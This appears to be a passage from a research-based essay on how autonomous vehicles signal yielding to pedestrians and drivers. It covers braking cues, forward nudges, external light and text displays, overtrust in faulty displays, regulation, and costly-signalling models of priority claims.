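Pedestrians went first in two typical situations, one where the car slowed at about 2.9 m/s² and braked hardest some 22 metres away, and another where it slowed at only 0.18 m/s² and braked hardest some 72 metres away. When the car went first, it had hardly slowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that people read late, hard braking and early, soft braking as yielding, but not late, soft braking. Their conclusion about early, soft braking is doubtful, because a car slowing at 0.18 m/s² needs almost 500 metres to stop from 48 km/h. These pedestrians were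 probably responding more to the long gap than to the braking. The researchers also acknowledge that some drivers may have braked because the pedestrian had already moved towards the road.

The sideways cue was small. On average, cars were 24 cm away from the pedestrian's side when the car went first and 15 cm away when the pedestrian did. A person at the kerb would struggle to notice that 9 cm difference in an approaching car.

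Other studies provide better evidence for early braking. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares a simulated pedestrian with data on human crossings. When cars approached at the same high speed, both the people and the simulated pedestrian set off sooner if the car began braking earlier and stopped farther from the crossing. In *How Should an Automated Vehicle Communicate Its Intention to a Pedestrian?*, researchers in Munich had people on a virtual street press a button once they understood what a car was going to do. They also advise that a yielding car should slow down early.

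*Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) found a weaker effect among 37 people in virtual reality. People took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross in front of a large vehicle when it braked promptly and stopped well back, and 9.7 seconds when it slowed gently and stopped closer. With a medium-sized car the difference was only 0.1 seconds, and individual times varied by several seconds.

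*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why stopping short works. It draws on research in which pedestrians decide in two stages. While a car is far off, people judge mainly by the time gap, the car's distance divided by its speed. If they reject that gap, they cross later only if the car clearly shows that it is yielding. A car that brakes at a constant rate to stop exactly where the person wants to cross signals yielding poorly, because its time gap keeps shrinking until it stops.

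The table compares two cars that brake from 50 km/h at 3 m/s². One stops at the pedestrian's path, while the other begins braking 8 metres earlier and stops 8 metres short of it.

| Seconds after braking begins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time gap, stopping at the path (s)** | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Time gap, stopping 8 m short (s)** | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

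Both cars are yielding throughout, but to a person who judges by the time gap, the first one looks more threatening every second. Amann and colleagues give a formula for how likely a pedestrian is to accept a given rate of change in the gap. It gives 7% for a car at constant speed, 15% for the first car in the table, and 50% for the second car after three seconds of braking. Pedestrians decide repeatedly, so they become more likely to have crossed the longer the cue lasts, and they will probably miss a slight, brief change. The percentages are illustrative, because the researchers took approximate values for the formula from earlier studies and tested their planner in simulation.

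### The price of a stop at 50 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) loses about 5.8 seconds by stopping to yield, plus any time it spends waiting. Braking at 3 m/s², it stops in 4.6 seconds and 13.9² / (2 × 3) = 32 metres. Regaining its speed at 2 m/s² takes another 6.9 seconds and 48 metres. It therefore takes 11.6 seconds to cover 80 metres, compared with 5.8 seconds at a steady 50 km/h. The car can switch on a lamp that means "I yield" without losing any time, and can then drive through anyway.

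Braking briefly delays a car much less than stopping. If the car brakes for one second and then recovers its speed, it loses 0.27 seconds. The delay grows with the square of the speed given up, so slowing to 25 km/h loses 1.4 seconds, a quarter of the time lost in a full stop. The more speed the car has lost, the harder it is to dismiss its braking as a bluff.

At a walking pace of 5 km/h, a car can stop within about 30 centimetres, and stopping and starting again delays it by only 0.6 seconds. A car that edges forward in a jam like the one in Austin therefore gives up almost nothing to send that signal, even though the signal is a movement.

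Holding speed works differently. It signals that the car will not yield, and the signal becomes more convincing as the car runs out of room to stop. From 32 metres away, the car can still stop comfortably. To stop from 20 metres, it must brake at 4.8 m/s², which would throw passengers forward. From 12 metres, it must brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. Any closer, and the car is committed to going because it cannot stop before the crossing point.

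By then the car is less than 0.9 seconds away. Another car at the same speed and distance cannot stop either, and a person already in the lane has almost no time to get out of it. A commitment settles a game of chicken only if the other player sees it early enough to yield, and this one comes just as the chance to yield disappears. The useful warning comes earlier, in the 1.4 seconds the car takes to go from 32 to 12 metres away. If it keeps its speed over that distance, a stop becomes less and less likely, and no responsible operator would let a robotaxi use that time to bluff.

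Stopping short gives a pedestrian a better guarantee of crossing safely. A car that has stopped 8 metres away and then accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds to reach the pedestrian's path. At an ordinary walking pace, someone can cross a three-metre lane in about 2.1 seconds. Even if the car starts moving just as they step out, they will be clear before it arrives, unless it accelerates unusually hard. A car that had stopped 2 metres away would arrive in 1.4 seconds, before they had finished crossing.

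### Is braking a handicap or an index?

Braking delays a vehicle, so it looks like a costly signal. Biologists have argued for decades about whether cost is what makes signals honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes the best-known answer, Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle. On this account, an honest signal must be so costly to produce that only high-quality individuals can bear the burden. The peacock's train is the standard example.

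An index is a signal that an animal cannot fake because the signal physically depends on the quality it shows. A tiger shows its size by scratching a tree as high as it can reach, and a smaller tiger cannot scratch as high, however hard it tries.

A yielding car loses 5.8 seconds because it stops, and it would lose them even if nobody were watching, so this delay should not be counted as a handicap taken on to signal. Only the extra time lost by departing from the most efficient stop is due to signalling. For example, braking at 2 m/s² instead of 3 m/s² means starting 16 metres earlier and losing another 1.2 seconds. The car may even recover that time, because a person who understands early that it is yielding can cross early, and the car may then not have to stop at all.

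This fits more recent work in biology better than it fits Zahavi. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* rejects the handicap principle and argues that honest signals can place no burden on the signaller or even benefit it, while cheating can be the wasteful option. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* covers both burdensome handicaps and burden-free cues in one theory, but agrees that honest signalling can take little from the signaller as long as faking it would be burdensome enough. A car that means to yield loses little or nothing extra by braking visibly, whereas a car that means to go first can imitate it convincingly only by giving up much of the time it wanted to save.

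Braking is best understood as the start of yielding and a sign of how much speed the car has already lost. The car cannot fake this loss. After slowing from 50 to 20 km/h, it needs more than four seconds to regain its speed at 2 m/s². But braking doesn't show whether the car will stop, because at 20 km/h it can still roll through the crossing.

### A forward nudge as persuasion

Creeping forward is the easiest of these cues to fake, so other drivers may learn to ignore it. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) work out how a vehicle could still influence those drivers by nudging forward. They start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender publicly commits to how often it will send each signal in each situation. The receiver uses this policy to infer what a signal implies.

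In their model, an autonomous vehicle and a human driver reach a junction at about the same time. The vehicle intends to go in 20% of such meetings and to stop in the rest. The driver can pull out recklessly or go only if the way is clear, with these scores:

| Driver's score | Vehicle goes | Vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Drives recklessly** | −3 | 1 |
| **Drives if clear** | 0 | −1 |

If the driver believes the vehicle will go with probability *p*, recklessness scores 1 − 4*p* on average and caution scores *p* − 1. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4. Without a signal, the driver puts this probability at 0.2 and drives recklessly, so the nudge has to raise it to 0.4. The vehicle's own score depends only on whether the driver is cautious.

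Peng and colleagues then add trust, a number *θ* between 0 and 1. A driver's belief after a nudge is a weighted average of the original 0.2 and the belief *q* that a fully trusting driver would hold:

belief = (1 − *θ*) × 0.2 + *θ* × *q*.

Their first theorem gives the minimum trust at which any signal can work. The strongest possible nudge would completely convince a fully trusting driver, making *q* = 1. The belief is then 0.2 + 0.8*θ*, which reaches 0.4 only if *θ* is at least 0.25. If a driver's trust is below 0.25, the vehicle should fall back on a safe policy such as always yielding.

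The second theorem gives the shortest nudge that will work. At a trust of 0.6, *q* has to reach 53%. The researchers assume that people associate longer nudges with going. On a scale from 0 to 2 units, a nudge of length *s* has likelihood *s*/2 if the vehicle means to go and 1 − *s*/2 if it means to stop. The shortest nudge that works is then 1.64 units, or 1.45 units for a driver with full trust.

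The last step is to decide how often to nudge. The vehicle always nudges when it is going to proceed, and also in 22% of the cases when it is going to stop, the highest share that keeps the signal persuasive. Nudges then occur in 37.5% of meetings, and nearly half of those nudges come from vehicles that are going to stop. Peng and colleagues call the method transparent because the policy is public, but many of the individual nudges are bluffs, meant to make drivers careful rather than to tell them what the vehicle will do.

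They simulated eight autonomous and eight human-driven vehicles for an hour on a figure-of-eight track with a junction in the middle.

| Vehicle's method | Meetings ending in a collision | Meetings in which the driver was cautious |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 0% | 0% |
| Nudge that assumes full trust | 20.3% | 0% |
| Nudge adjusted to real trust | 0% | 38.0% |

Without nudges, the autonomous vehicles always yielded and traffic backed up behind them. A nudge of 1.45 units was not quite enough to make the other drivers yield, but the vehicles proceeded as if it were and collided with them.

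The simulated drivers follow the model's own formula, so these results confirm the arithmetic and show little about people. The vehicle also knows each driver's trust exactly, and its nudge has no margin for error. If a driver's trust were 0.59 instead of 0.60, the belief would stop just short of 0.4 and the collisions would return. The scores make a crash only three times as bad as getting through is good. If a crash were more than eight times as bad, a driver who believed 0.2 would already be cautious and the vehicle would gain nothing from nudging. The method is useful only for drivers who greatly underrate how bad a crash would be, or who are nearly certain that the vehicle will stop.

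Peng and colleagues justify the bluffing partly by claiming, citing earlier research, that assertive driving strategies work in first encounters but lose their effect with repetition, and that drivers may then become more reckless. If a vehicle nudged forward every time, for example, drivers would soon learn that the nudge meant nothing. The paper presents no data of its own on this. The Leeds experiment offers some related evidence, because pedestrians became more willing to cross in front of cars three or four seconds away over four encounters with each type of crossing. But those pedestrians faced human drivers, who did not begin braking any harder or sooner.

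Small movements may also fail to convey intent the first time they are used. Lee and Domeyer summarise a simulator study in which vehicles slowed briefly to signal their intention to drivers considering overtaking. This did not change which gaps the drivers accepted or how quickly they responded, perhaps because they could not see the decelerations well enough in the simulator.

### How clearly human drivers signal

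Human drivers may not be good models for making a vehicle's motion readable, although copying them is a natural approach. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much drivers reveal through their movements before a lane change. A movement counts as informative if it changes what another driver should believe. For example, a drift towards the line that raises the other driver's estimated probability of a lane change from 50% to 90% conveys about half a bit of information, while one that leaves it at 50% conveys none.

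The model has three such quantities. "Pride" is how much a driver's movement shows about how determined they are to change lanes, and "prejudice" is how much the other driver's movement shows about how determined they are not to make room. "Inquiry" is how much a driver can expect to learn from the other's reaction to a move. For instance, a driver might ease off and drift towards the next lane to find out whether the other driver will let them in.

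The researchers fitted the model to 40 lane changes from recordings of American highway traffic, estimating how much each driver seemed to value self-interest, courtesy, pride and inquiry. In test scenes where drivers had to change lanes, the model's error in predicting a car's position after three seconds was 1.46 metres, compared with 1.72 metres for a model without communication. Self-interest alone does not seem to fully explain drivers' movements.

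But the average weight on pride was negative for both required and optional lane changes. For optional changes, only two of 16 drivers had a positive weight. Li and colleagues conclude that people seldom choose to express themselves clearly when changing lanes. A vehicle that copied them would drive naturally but leave others unsure of its intent.

The researchers also tested whether their measures match what drivers experience, using ten people in linked simulators. Pride correlated with drivers' own ratings of how clearly they had expressed themselves, but only at low levels, and the correlation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). At high levels, road rage seemed to make drivers' signals less clear.

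### When a car slows for another reason

A car that seems to be yielding may be slowing for another reason, such as an upcoming turn, a rough road, a passenger who wants to get out or an object its software can't identify with confidence. In *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*, Kitazaki and Myhre tested how sure people are of another driver's intent. They showed 65 people animations, seen from above, of another car approaching an uncontrolled intersection. When the cars' paths crossed at right angles and the other car sped up, people became more confident that they knew what its driver intended. When it slowed down, they said they would yield less often, but their confidence stayed low until the experimenter added a "go ahead" wave.

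Slowing did raise confidence when the other car was turning left across the participant's path, where nearly everyone knew that the participant had priority. Motion seems to work best when it confirms a rule people already expect the other driver to follow, so it is weaker where no rule applies.

Exaggerating a car's motion does not necessarily make its intent clear. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2019), 22 people crossed a virtual street in front of cars with 15 different patterns of movement. In one pattern, a car waiting six metres away jumped forward when the person looked at it or approached the kerb, then braked at once. Some participants took this as a threat, and one said "it was intentionally trying to make me scared". Others thought the car had not noticed them at first and had stopped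 once it did, and one of them reported high trust for that reason. Despite any confusion, most people still crossed in front of cars that moved strangely.

Some changes of speed are also hard to see. Most participants in a study by Schmidt and colleagues recognised braking and acceleration at low speeds. At higher speeds and greater distances, most said the car had kept a constant speed, even though one of these cars slowed from 106 to 40 km/h over eight seconds. This limits how early a car can begin signalling by braking alone. A light that comes on with the brakes, like the frontal brake light that Eisele and Petzoldt tested in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians’ willingness to cross*, could show when braking begins.

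Braking too gently can also cause confusion. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review, notes that a car which approaches slowly while yielding can be hard to understand. A cautious robotaxi that rolls towards a crossing at walking pace may look undecided, even if its software decided to stop much earlier. Stopping clearly short helps, because the person waiting can see the space the car has left, and a car has few reasons other than yielding to stop 8 metres before an empty crossing.

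Harkin notes in *Interaction at Intersections* that most of the evidence on motion cues comes from fairly simple manoeuvres. A car approaching one pedestrian on a straight road can show that it is yielding by slowing down and stopping short, but vehicles already face to face on a narrow street cannot. Their clearest remaining option is to reverse into a gap, if the road behind them is free.

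## The case for lights and displays addressed to people

A robotaxi has no driver who can nod or wave, and people often fail to notice a distant car braking. An external display, meaning any light, text or sound on the outside of a vehicle, could tell people what the vehicle is doing or about to do. Researchers usually call this an external human–machine interface, or eHMI. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on eHMIs. They trace the first known patent to Google in 2013, and research began to grow quickly in 2018.

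The main advantage of a light over braking is that people can learn sooner that the car will stop. The car in the earlier example, which stops from 50 km/h, begins to brake with 32 metres left. Someone who needs a full second to notice the braking will notice it when the car has 20 metres left. If the software has already decided to stop, it can switch on a light one second before the brakes, with 46 metres left. The person then learns of the decision two seconds sooner and may have crossed before the car has to stop completely.

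In the second before the car brakes, the light signals an intention that the car has not yet acted on. An operator has little reason to fake the signal, but it can still mislead people if the lamp fails, the car changes its plan, or the wrong person acts on the message.

### The main designs

Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, showed videos of six common visual designs to focus groups of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, researchers and designers. The table lists these six designs, plus marker lamps and sound.

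| Design | What people see or hear | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Marker lamp | A distinctive light, such as turquoise, while the software drives | No human is driving |
| Detection marker | A cyan square on the windscreen that points at a pedestrian and follows them | "I have seen you", and the car will yield |
| Light bar | A cyan bar that glows steadily while driving and pulses once a second while yielding | "I am yielding" |
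| Text | "DRIVING", "YIELDING" or "STOPPED" on the bumper | What the car is doing |
| Symbol | A pedestrian icon that lights up on the bumper | "I am yielding" |
| Road projection | Arrows on the road ahead, ending in a line | Where the car will stop |
| Smile | A flat line on the bumper that curves upwards | "I am yielding" |
| Sound | Speech, a bell or a hum | Depends on the design |

Each design has a drawback. Text works only for people who can read the language. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which some listeners found a bell calm and friendly while others took it as an urgent warning. Light bars don't depend on language, but people have to learn what they mean, and researchers have not settled on one meaning.

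In the videos that Xu and colleagues used, the bar goes dark once the car has stopped. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cyan bar that keeps blinking while the car stands still and goes dark when the car is not yielding. A pedestrian who had learned one version could badly misread the other.

### Trials with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most experiments have put one pedestrian in front of one car. Colley and colleagues had 40 people, aged 21 to 30, each walk across a street, drive through a junction and cycle past a side road in virtual reality. Each person went through 18 encounters, half of them with the light bar, and nobody told them what the light meant. In the driving task, three vehicles at a junction each had to wait for another under German priority rules, which is the kind of deadlock a signal should resolve.

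The last column of the table gives an effect size from 0 (no difference between the two conditions) to 1 (no overlap). A value of 0.40 means that, ignoring ties, a rating with the light is higher than a rating without it in 70% of comparisons.

| Measure | No light | Light | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.41 |
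| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.45 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 | 0.30 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s | 0.16 |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s | 0.11 |

The light changed people's feelings much more than their behaviour. Drivers entered the deadlocked junction 1.3 seconds sooner, pedestrians set off no sooner, and cyclists arrived 1.4 seconds later. The cyclists had priority over a car about to turn across their path, and may have taken its blinking light as a warning. In two of the three traffic conditions, they also spent more of their time looking at the autonomous cars when the light was on.

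Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. This is reasonable given the ratings, but the cyclists' delay counts against it. The car each participant encountered also yielded in every trial. The experiment therefore shows that people like a light that is always accurate, but it did not test how they would respond to a wrong signal.

Sound seems less effective than light at getting people to cross. In a virtual-reality experiment by Xu and colleagues with 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people, visual displays and spoken messages both raised trust and perceived safety, but only the visual displays led people to step into the road sooner.

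### A display that comes on only when needed

A display that is always on competes for attention with everything else on the street. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built one that comes on only when the car and the pedestrian seem to be misreading each other. The software starts by calculating the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian to the point of conflict at the same moment as the car:

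*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

Here *T* is the car's time to that point, *d* is the pedestrian's distance from it and *v* is the pedestrian's speed. Suppose the car is three seconds away. Someone standing 3 metres from the point would have to accelerate at 0.67 m/s² to meet the car there, so they will probably let it pass. Someone 2 metres away and walking at 1.4 m/s would have to slow down to meet it, so they will probably cross first. The software makes the same calculation with the roles reversed. Sun and colleagues used 275 encounters from drone footage to find the boundary between yielding and going, and their classifier was right 95% to 96% of the time.

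The software then expresses each side's leaning as a number between 0 (will yield) and 1 (will go), written *c* for the car and *p* for the pedestrian, and combines them:

score = *c*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

If *c* and *p* were independent probabilities that the car and the pedestrian go, the score would be the chance that exactly one of them goes, which is the outcome both need in a game of chicken. The display comes on whenever the score is below 0.9. With 0.05 for the car and 0.95 for the pedestrian, the score is 0.905, so the display stays dark. With 0.1 for both, each is likely to hesitate and the score is 0.18, so the display comes on.

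Sun and colleagues tested this on 32 people in virtual reality. A car approached at 25 km/h, began braking 15 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short. With no display, people started to cross 6.9 seconds after first looking at the car. They started after 5.4 seconds with a "WALK" sign that came on whenever the car was within 25 metres, and after 4.8 seconds with the adaptive sign. The total gain is large, about one standard deviation, but more than two-thirds of it came from having any sign at all.

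The better argument for the adaptive display is that it distracts people less. When the car did not yield, the display showed "DON'T WALK" in only 17 of 32 encounters, because in the rest the car's movement had already made clear who would go first. People rated their attention to the surrounding traffic at 7.1 out of 10 with no display, 6.0 with the fixed one and 7.2 with the adaptive one. Their attention to traffic mattered because a human-driven car was also approaching in the opposite lane.

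### "Braking" or "Walk"

The signs in that experiment told pedestrians what to do. A display can instead show what the car is doing, for example with the word "Braking". Tran and colleagues found that reviews of the field mostly favour statements about the car, even though participants in trials sometimes prefer instructions.

Displays should show what the car is doing rather than tell people what to do, mainly because everyone in sight can read the same display. Suppose a car is braking for a woman at a crossing while a man waits on the kerb 15 metres closer to the car. "Braking" is true for both of them, but "Walk" is good advice only for her, because the man could step out in front of a car that has no room to stop for him.

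Designers have tried to aim messages at particular people. The detection marker points at the person the car has detected, though two people standing close together may not be able to tell which of them it is pointing at. A line projected onto the road avoids this problem by showing everyone where the car will stop. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison of four designs in which people preferred projection when a car had to deal with several pedestrians.

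A display on one car cannot guarantee what the car in the next lane will do. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested this situation with 45 people, aged 20 to 28, who crossed a virtual street with autonomous cars in two lanes. The cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. Some cars displayed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), some displayed instructions ("Walk" or "Stop") and some displayed nothing.

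When no car had a display, people waited 11.7 seconds before setting off. When only the cars in the nearer lane had displays, they waited 8.9 seconds if the displays showed statements about the car and 7.6 if they showed instructions. When the cars in both lanes had displays, they waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds. Displays may therefore lengthen the wait once every car has one.

Ye and colleagues also estimated how often a yielding car's display misled people about the other lane. They counted a person as misled if the person spent unusually little time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the yielding car had no display. The table gives the share of the 45 people who met this definition.

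| Yielding lane and its display | Other lane shows nothing | Other lane shows "Driving" | Other lane shows "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Far lane yields, "Braking"** | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| **Far lane yields, "Walk"** | 53% | 9% | 47% |
| **Near lane yields, "Braking"** | 16% | 29% | 31% |
| **Near lane yields, "Walk"** | 42% | 4% | 4% |

The "Walk" display was most dangerous on a car in the far lane. More than half of the participants then paid too little attention to the nearer cars, which were still moving. Displaying "Stop" on the nearer cars hardly helped, while "Driving" cut that share to 9%. A pedestrian who sees "Walk" on one car and "Stop" on another must guess which order to obey, whereas "Driving" clearly describes the car displaying it.

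But "Braking" did not always do better than "Walk". When the near lane yielded and the far lane also had displays, "Braking" misled about 30% of people and "Walk" misled 4%. Across all the combinations in the table, "Walk" misled people in 27% of trials and "Braking" in 17%. This overall difference supports the preference for statements about the car, but less strongly than the 53% figure alone suggests.

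Short glances and short waits are only indirect signs of danger, since some of the people who met the definition may have judged the gap quickly. Ye and colleagues also measured a more direct sign, the time between a person leaving a near-lane car's path and the car arriving there. It averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with them. The two lowest averages, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds, came when cars in one lane showed statements and cars in the other showed instructions. Both are below 1.5 seconds, the threshold under which Ye and colleagues count a serious conflict. Such mixtures would be routine on a street where each manufacturer chose its own kind of message.

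### When the display is wrong

Every message in that experiment was true of the car that showed it, but researchers had begun testing false messages several years earlier. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people encounter cars with displays in virtual reality and exposed one group to erroneous displays to see how this affected their trust. If the groups were equal, each had nine people, and a comparison that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.4 standard deviations.

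Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test, reported in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people each made 50 crossing decisions in a room with a street projected around them. The car either did not yield or began yielding 33 or 43 metres away, and when it yielded its display was sometimes on and sometimes off. In two trials the display came on but the car did not stop. Kaleefathullah and colleagues call it misuse when someone enters the road because they follow the message uncritically. Ye and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a display can prompt people to cross too early, even when crossing is unsafe.

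The danger in such trials is overtrust. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* describes it as trust that exceeds what the system can do, so that people pay too little attention to how the car is moving. The opposite error is distrust, where people ignore a display that is usually right and lose its benefit.

A run of true displays justifies only limited confidence in the next one. Suppose a person starts with no idea how reliable displays are. After *n* true displays and no false ones, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated trials, gives an estimated chance of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that the next display will be true. After 50 true displays, this is 98%. In the game of chicken set out earlier, a driver who pulls out in one step has to be 99.5% sure that the other will yield, which takes 198 true displays. One false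 display then lowers the estimate to 99.0%, and it takes another 199 true ones to return to 99.5%.

People do not keep such counts, and a pedestrian has more to lose than the driver in that example. But nobody has to rely on the display alone. A person who can also see the car slowing depends on the display much less, so its timing matters. Kaleefathullah and colleagues compared a display that came on one second before the car began to brake with one that came on a second after. The earlier display gives people more time, but those who act on it at once have nothing else to go on. Most of that extra time is lost with the later display, but people can already see the car slowing when it comes on.

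A light wired to the brakes cannot signal a stop that the car has only planned, but it also cannot come on while the car continues at full speed, unless the wiring fails. For a fleet that will meet millions of pedestrians, this is probably better than a light that signals planned stops, at least until operators can show how often their cars make the stops they plan.

Researchers have paid less attention to the risks and long-term effects of displays than to designing new ones. Of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 163 test some form of light and 153 some kind of screen. Only 14 deal with malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust, and 13 with how people respond as displays become familiar.

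### Is the field converging?

Tran and colleagues find that research on external vehicle displays is partly converging. Researchers broadly agree that displays should use simple visual cues to make a vehicle's intent clear, and should describe the car rather than instruct the pedestrian. They still disagree about whether displays are necessary, and about colours, positions and the choice between light, text and sound.

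Critics argue that people already read the car's movement well enough, and that displays compete for their limited attention. Supporters reply that displays can replace eye contact, prevent people from misreading a car's movement and show that no human is driving. Tran and colleagues think it more useful to ask when a display is needed, for whom and in what form. The results of Sun and colleagues also suggest that the need depends on the situation, since their display was needed in every encounter with a yielding car but in only about half of encounters with a car that kept going.

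The review also describes how researchers and carmakers propose many designs, companies put a few on the road and regulators permit fewer still. A design can get through this process because it is cheap, durable and legal, even if it doesn't help anyone cross, so Tran and colleagues are too generous in regarding the narrowing as a form of convergence. Only ten of the publications they reviewed study vehicles on real roads. They also cite an earlier review which found that virtual-reality experiments tend to give clear, positive results, while tests with physical vehicles give more mixed ones.

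### What robotaxis carry and what regulators allow

The equipment on robotaxis is modest compared with laboratory designs. In Tran and colleagues' records, which run to late 2025, Waymo has the most elaborate system. In 2020 it fitted a dome of LEDs on the roof that showed an identifier to help riders find their car. By 2023 the dome could also show icons that warned of pedestrians crossing or passengers getting in and out, and messages to cyclists about opening doors. Waymo had also added audio alerts for emergency crews by then, and in 2025 it added reversing beeps, which the law requires. None of these functions signals to an oncoming driver that the Waymo will yield.

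Zoox used coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu's Apollo and Pony.ai relied mainly on the vehicle's movement, and WeRide used a conventional horn in keeping with local habits. Drive.ai and the shuttle maker Navya had tried text, symbols and emoji.

Regulation of these signals has lagged behind their design. As of late 2025, Singapore was the only country in the review with an enacted law on autonomous vehicles' external signals. Its rules require distinctive lighting to show that a vehicle is driving itself. China had drafted a national standard for marker lamps, and Mercedes-Benz had obtained approval for turquoise ones. The standards bodies SAE and ISO had published recommendations, which are not binding in themselves.

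Older rules on vehicle lighting limit what manufacturers can add. The United States and Canada restrict the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of exterior lamps. A United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, which restricts projection, the one design that shows everybody where a car will stop.

The marker lamp is therefore the closest of these designs to becoming standard. It signals that no human is driving, but a pedestrian at the kerb mostly needs to know whether the car will stop, and none of the rules in the review requires a vehicle to show that.

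## The case for making a claim to priority cost something

A display can show whether a car will stop, but if it could also read "passenger in a hurry", any car could show that message for free, whether or not it was true. In the earlier example, all ten vehicles claimed to be in a hurry, although only one was. The standard remedy in economics and biology is to attach a price to the claim. If the price is more than an unhurried vehicle would gain from the claim but less than a hurried one would, only hurried vehicles will pay it, so others can believe them.

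### Spence, Zahavi and Grafen

The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea for hiring in 1973. Suppose an able worker produces 2 units of output and a less able one produces 1, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Each year of education takes effort worth half a unit to an able worker and a full unit to a less able one. The employer pays 2 units to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying therefore raises a worker's pay by 1 unit, but it takes effort worth 0.75 to the able worker and 1.5 to the less able one. Only the able worker gains by qualifying, so the employer can tell the two apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

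Two years later Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, the account of the peacock's train described earlier. He put forward several versions, according to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, and Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form in 1990. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) sets out Grafen's formula, in which each extra unit of display multiplies a male's payoff by his quality, a number between 0.2 and 0.8. With each extra unit, a male of quality 0.8 keeps 80% of his payoff, while a male of quality 0.2 keeps 20% and does better with a short train.

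In both models, an honest signal costs its sender less than the same signal would cost a liar. A fixed price on the road works differently, because every vehicle pays the same but one in a hurry gains more by going first. The closest case in biology is begging by young birds, which Charles Godfray modelled in 1991. Loud calls attract predators whether or not the chick is hungry, but a hungry chick gains more from a meal.

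### A price that only urgent vehicles pay

Suppose that two vehicles reach a gap and one must wait 3 seconds for the other. Each second counts triple for an urgent vehicle, so the delay counts as 3 for an ordinary vehicle and 9 for an urgent one. Each vehicle can claim priority. If only one claims it, that vehicle goes first. If both claim it or neither does, a coin toss decides.

| Chance that A goes first | B claims | B does not claim |
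|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | 50% | 100% |
| **A does not claim** | 0% | 50% |

Claiming raises A's chance of going first by one half whatever B does, so A does not have to guess B's choice. A claim is therefore worth half the cost of waiting, or 1.5 to an ordinary vehicle and 4.5 to an urgent one. If the price of a claim is between 1.5 and 4.5, only urgent vehicles claim. Every vehicle claims at a lower price, and none does at a higher one.

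Requiring a vehicle to stand still for *t* seconds before claiming priority would not show whether it is in a hurry. An ordinary vehicle would accept the wait if *t* were below 1.5. An urgent vehicle would lose 3*t* from the same wait, which is less than 4.5 only if *t* is also below 1.5, so both kinds would accept the same waits. Time lost by braking is a poor signal of need for the same reason. Money, energy and credits can work because a unit of them is worth no more to a passenger who is late.

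### What the price saves and what it wastes

If one vehicle in ten is urgent, 81% of meetings are between two ordinary vehicles, 1% are between two urgent ones and 18% are mixed. Sending the urgent vehicle first helps only in the mixed meetings, where it reduces the average loss from 6, with a coin toss, to 3. This saves an average of 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 per meeting.

If the price is lost, as when a vehicle burns energy to make its claim, the waste per meeting is 0.2 times the price, because there are 0.2 claims per meeting on average. Once the price is above 2.7, this waste exceeds 0.54, the gain from perfect sorting over a coin toss. A lost price of 3 or 4 would therefore sort the vehicles perfectly but leave them worse off overall than a coin toss.

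This break-even price falls as the share of urgent vehicles, *s*, rises. Sorting saves 3 × 2*s*(1 − *s*) per meeting and claims waste 2*s* times the price, so the two are equal at a price of 3(1 − *s*). When half the vehicles are urgent, the break-even price is 1.5, which is also the lowest price that sorts at all. When more than half are urgent, any price that is lost wastes more than sorting saves.

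The waste disappears if the claimant pays the other vehicle. A also receives a payment if B claims, but nothing A does affects this. Claiming still costs A the full price and raises its chance of priority by one half, so the bounds stay at 1.5 and 4.5. The table compares the average losses.

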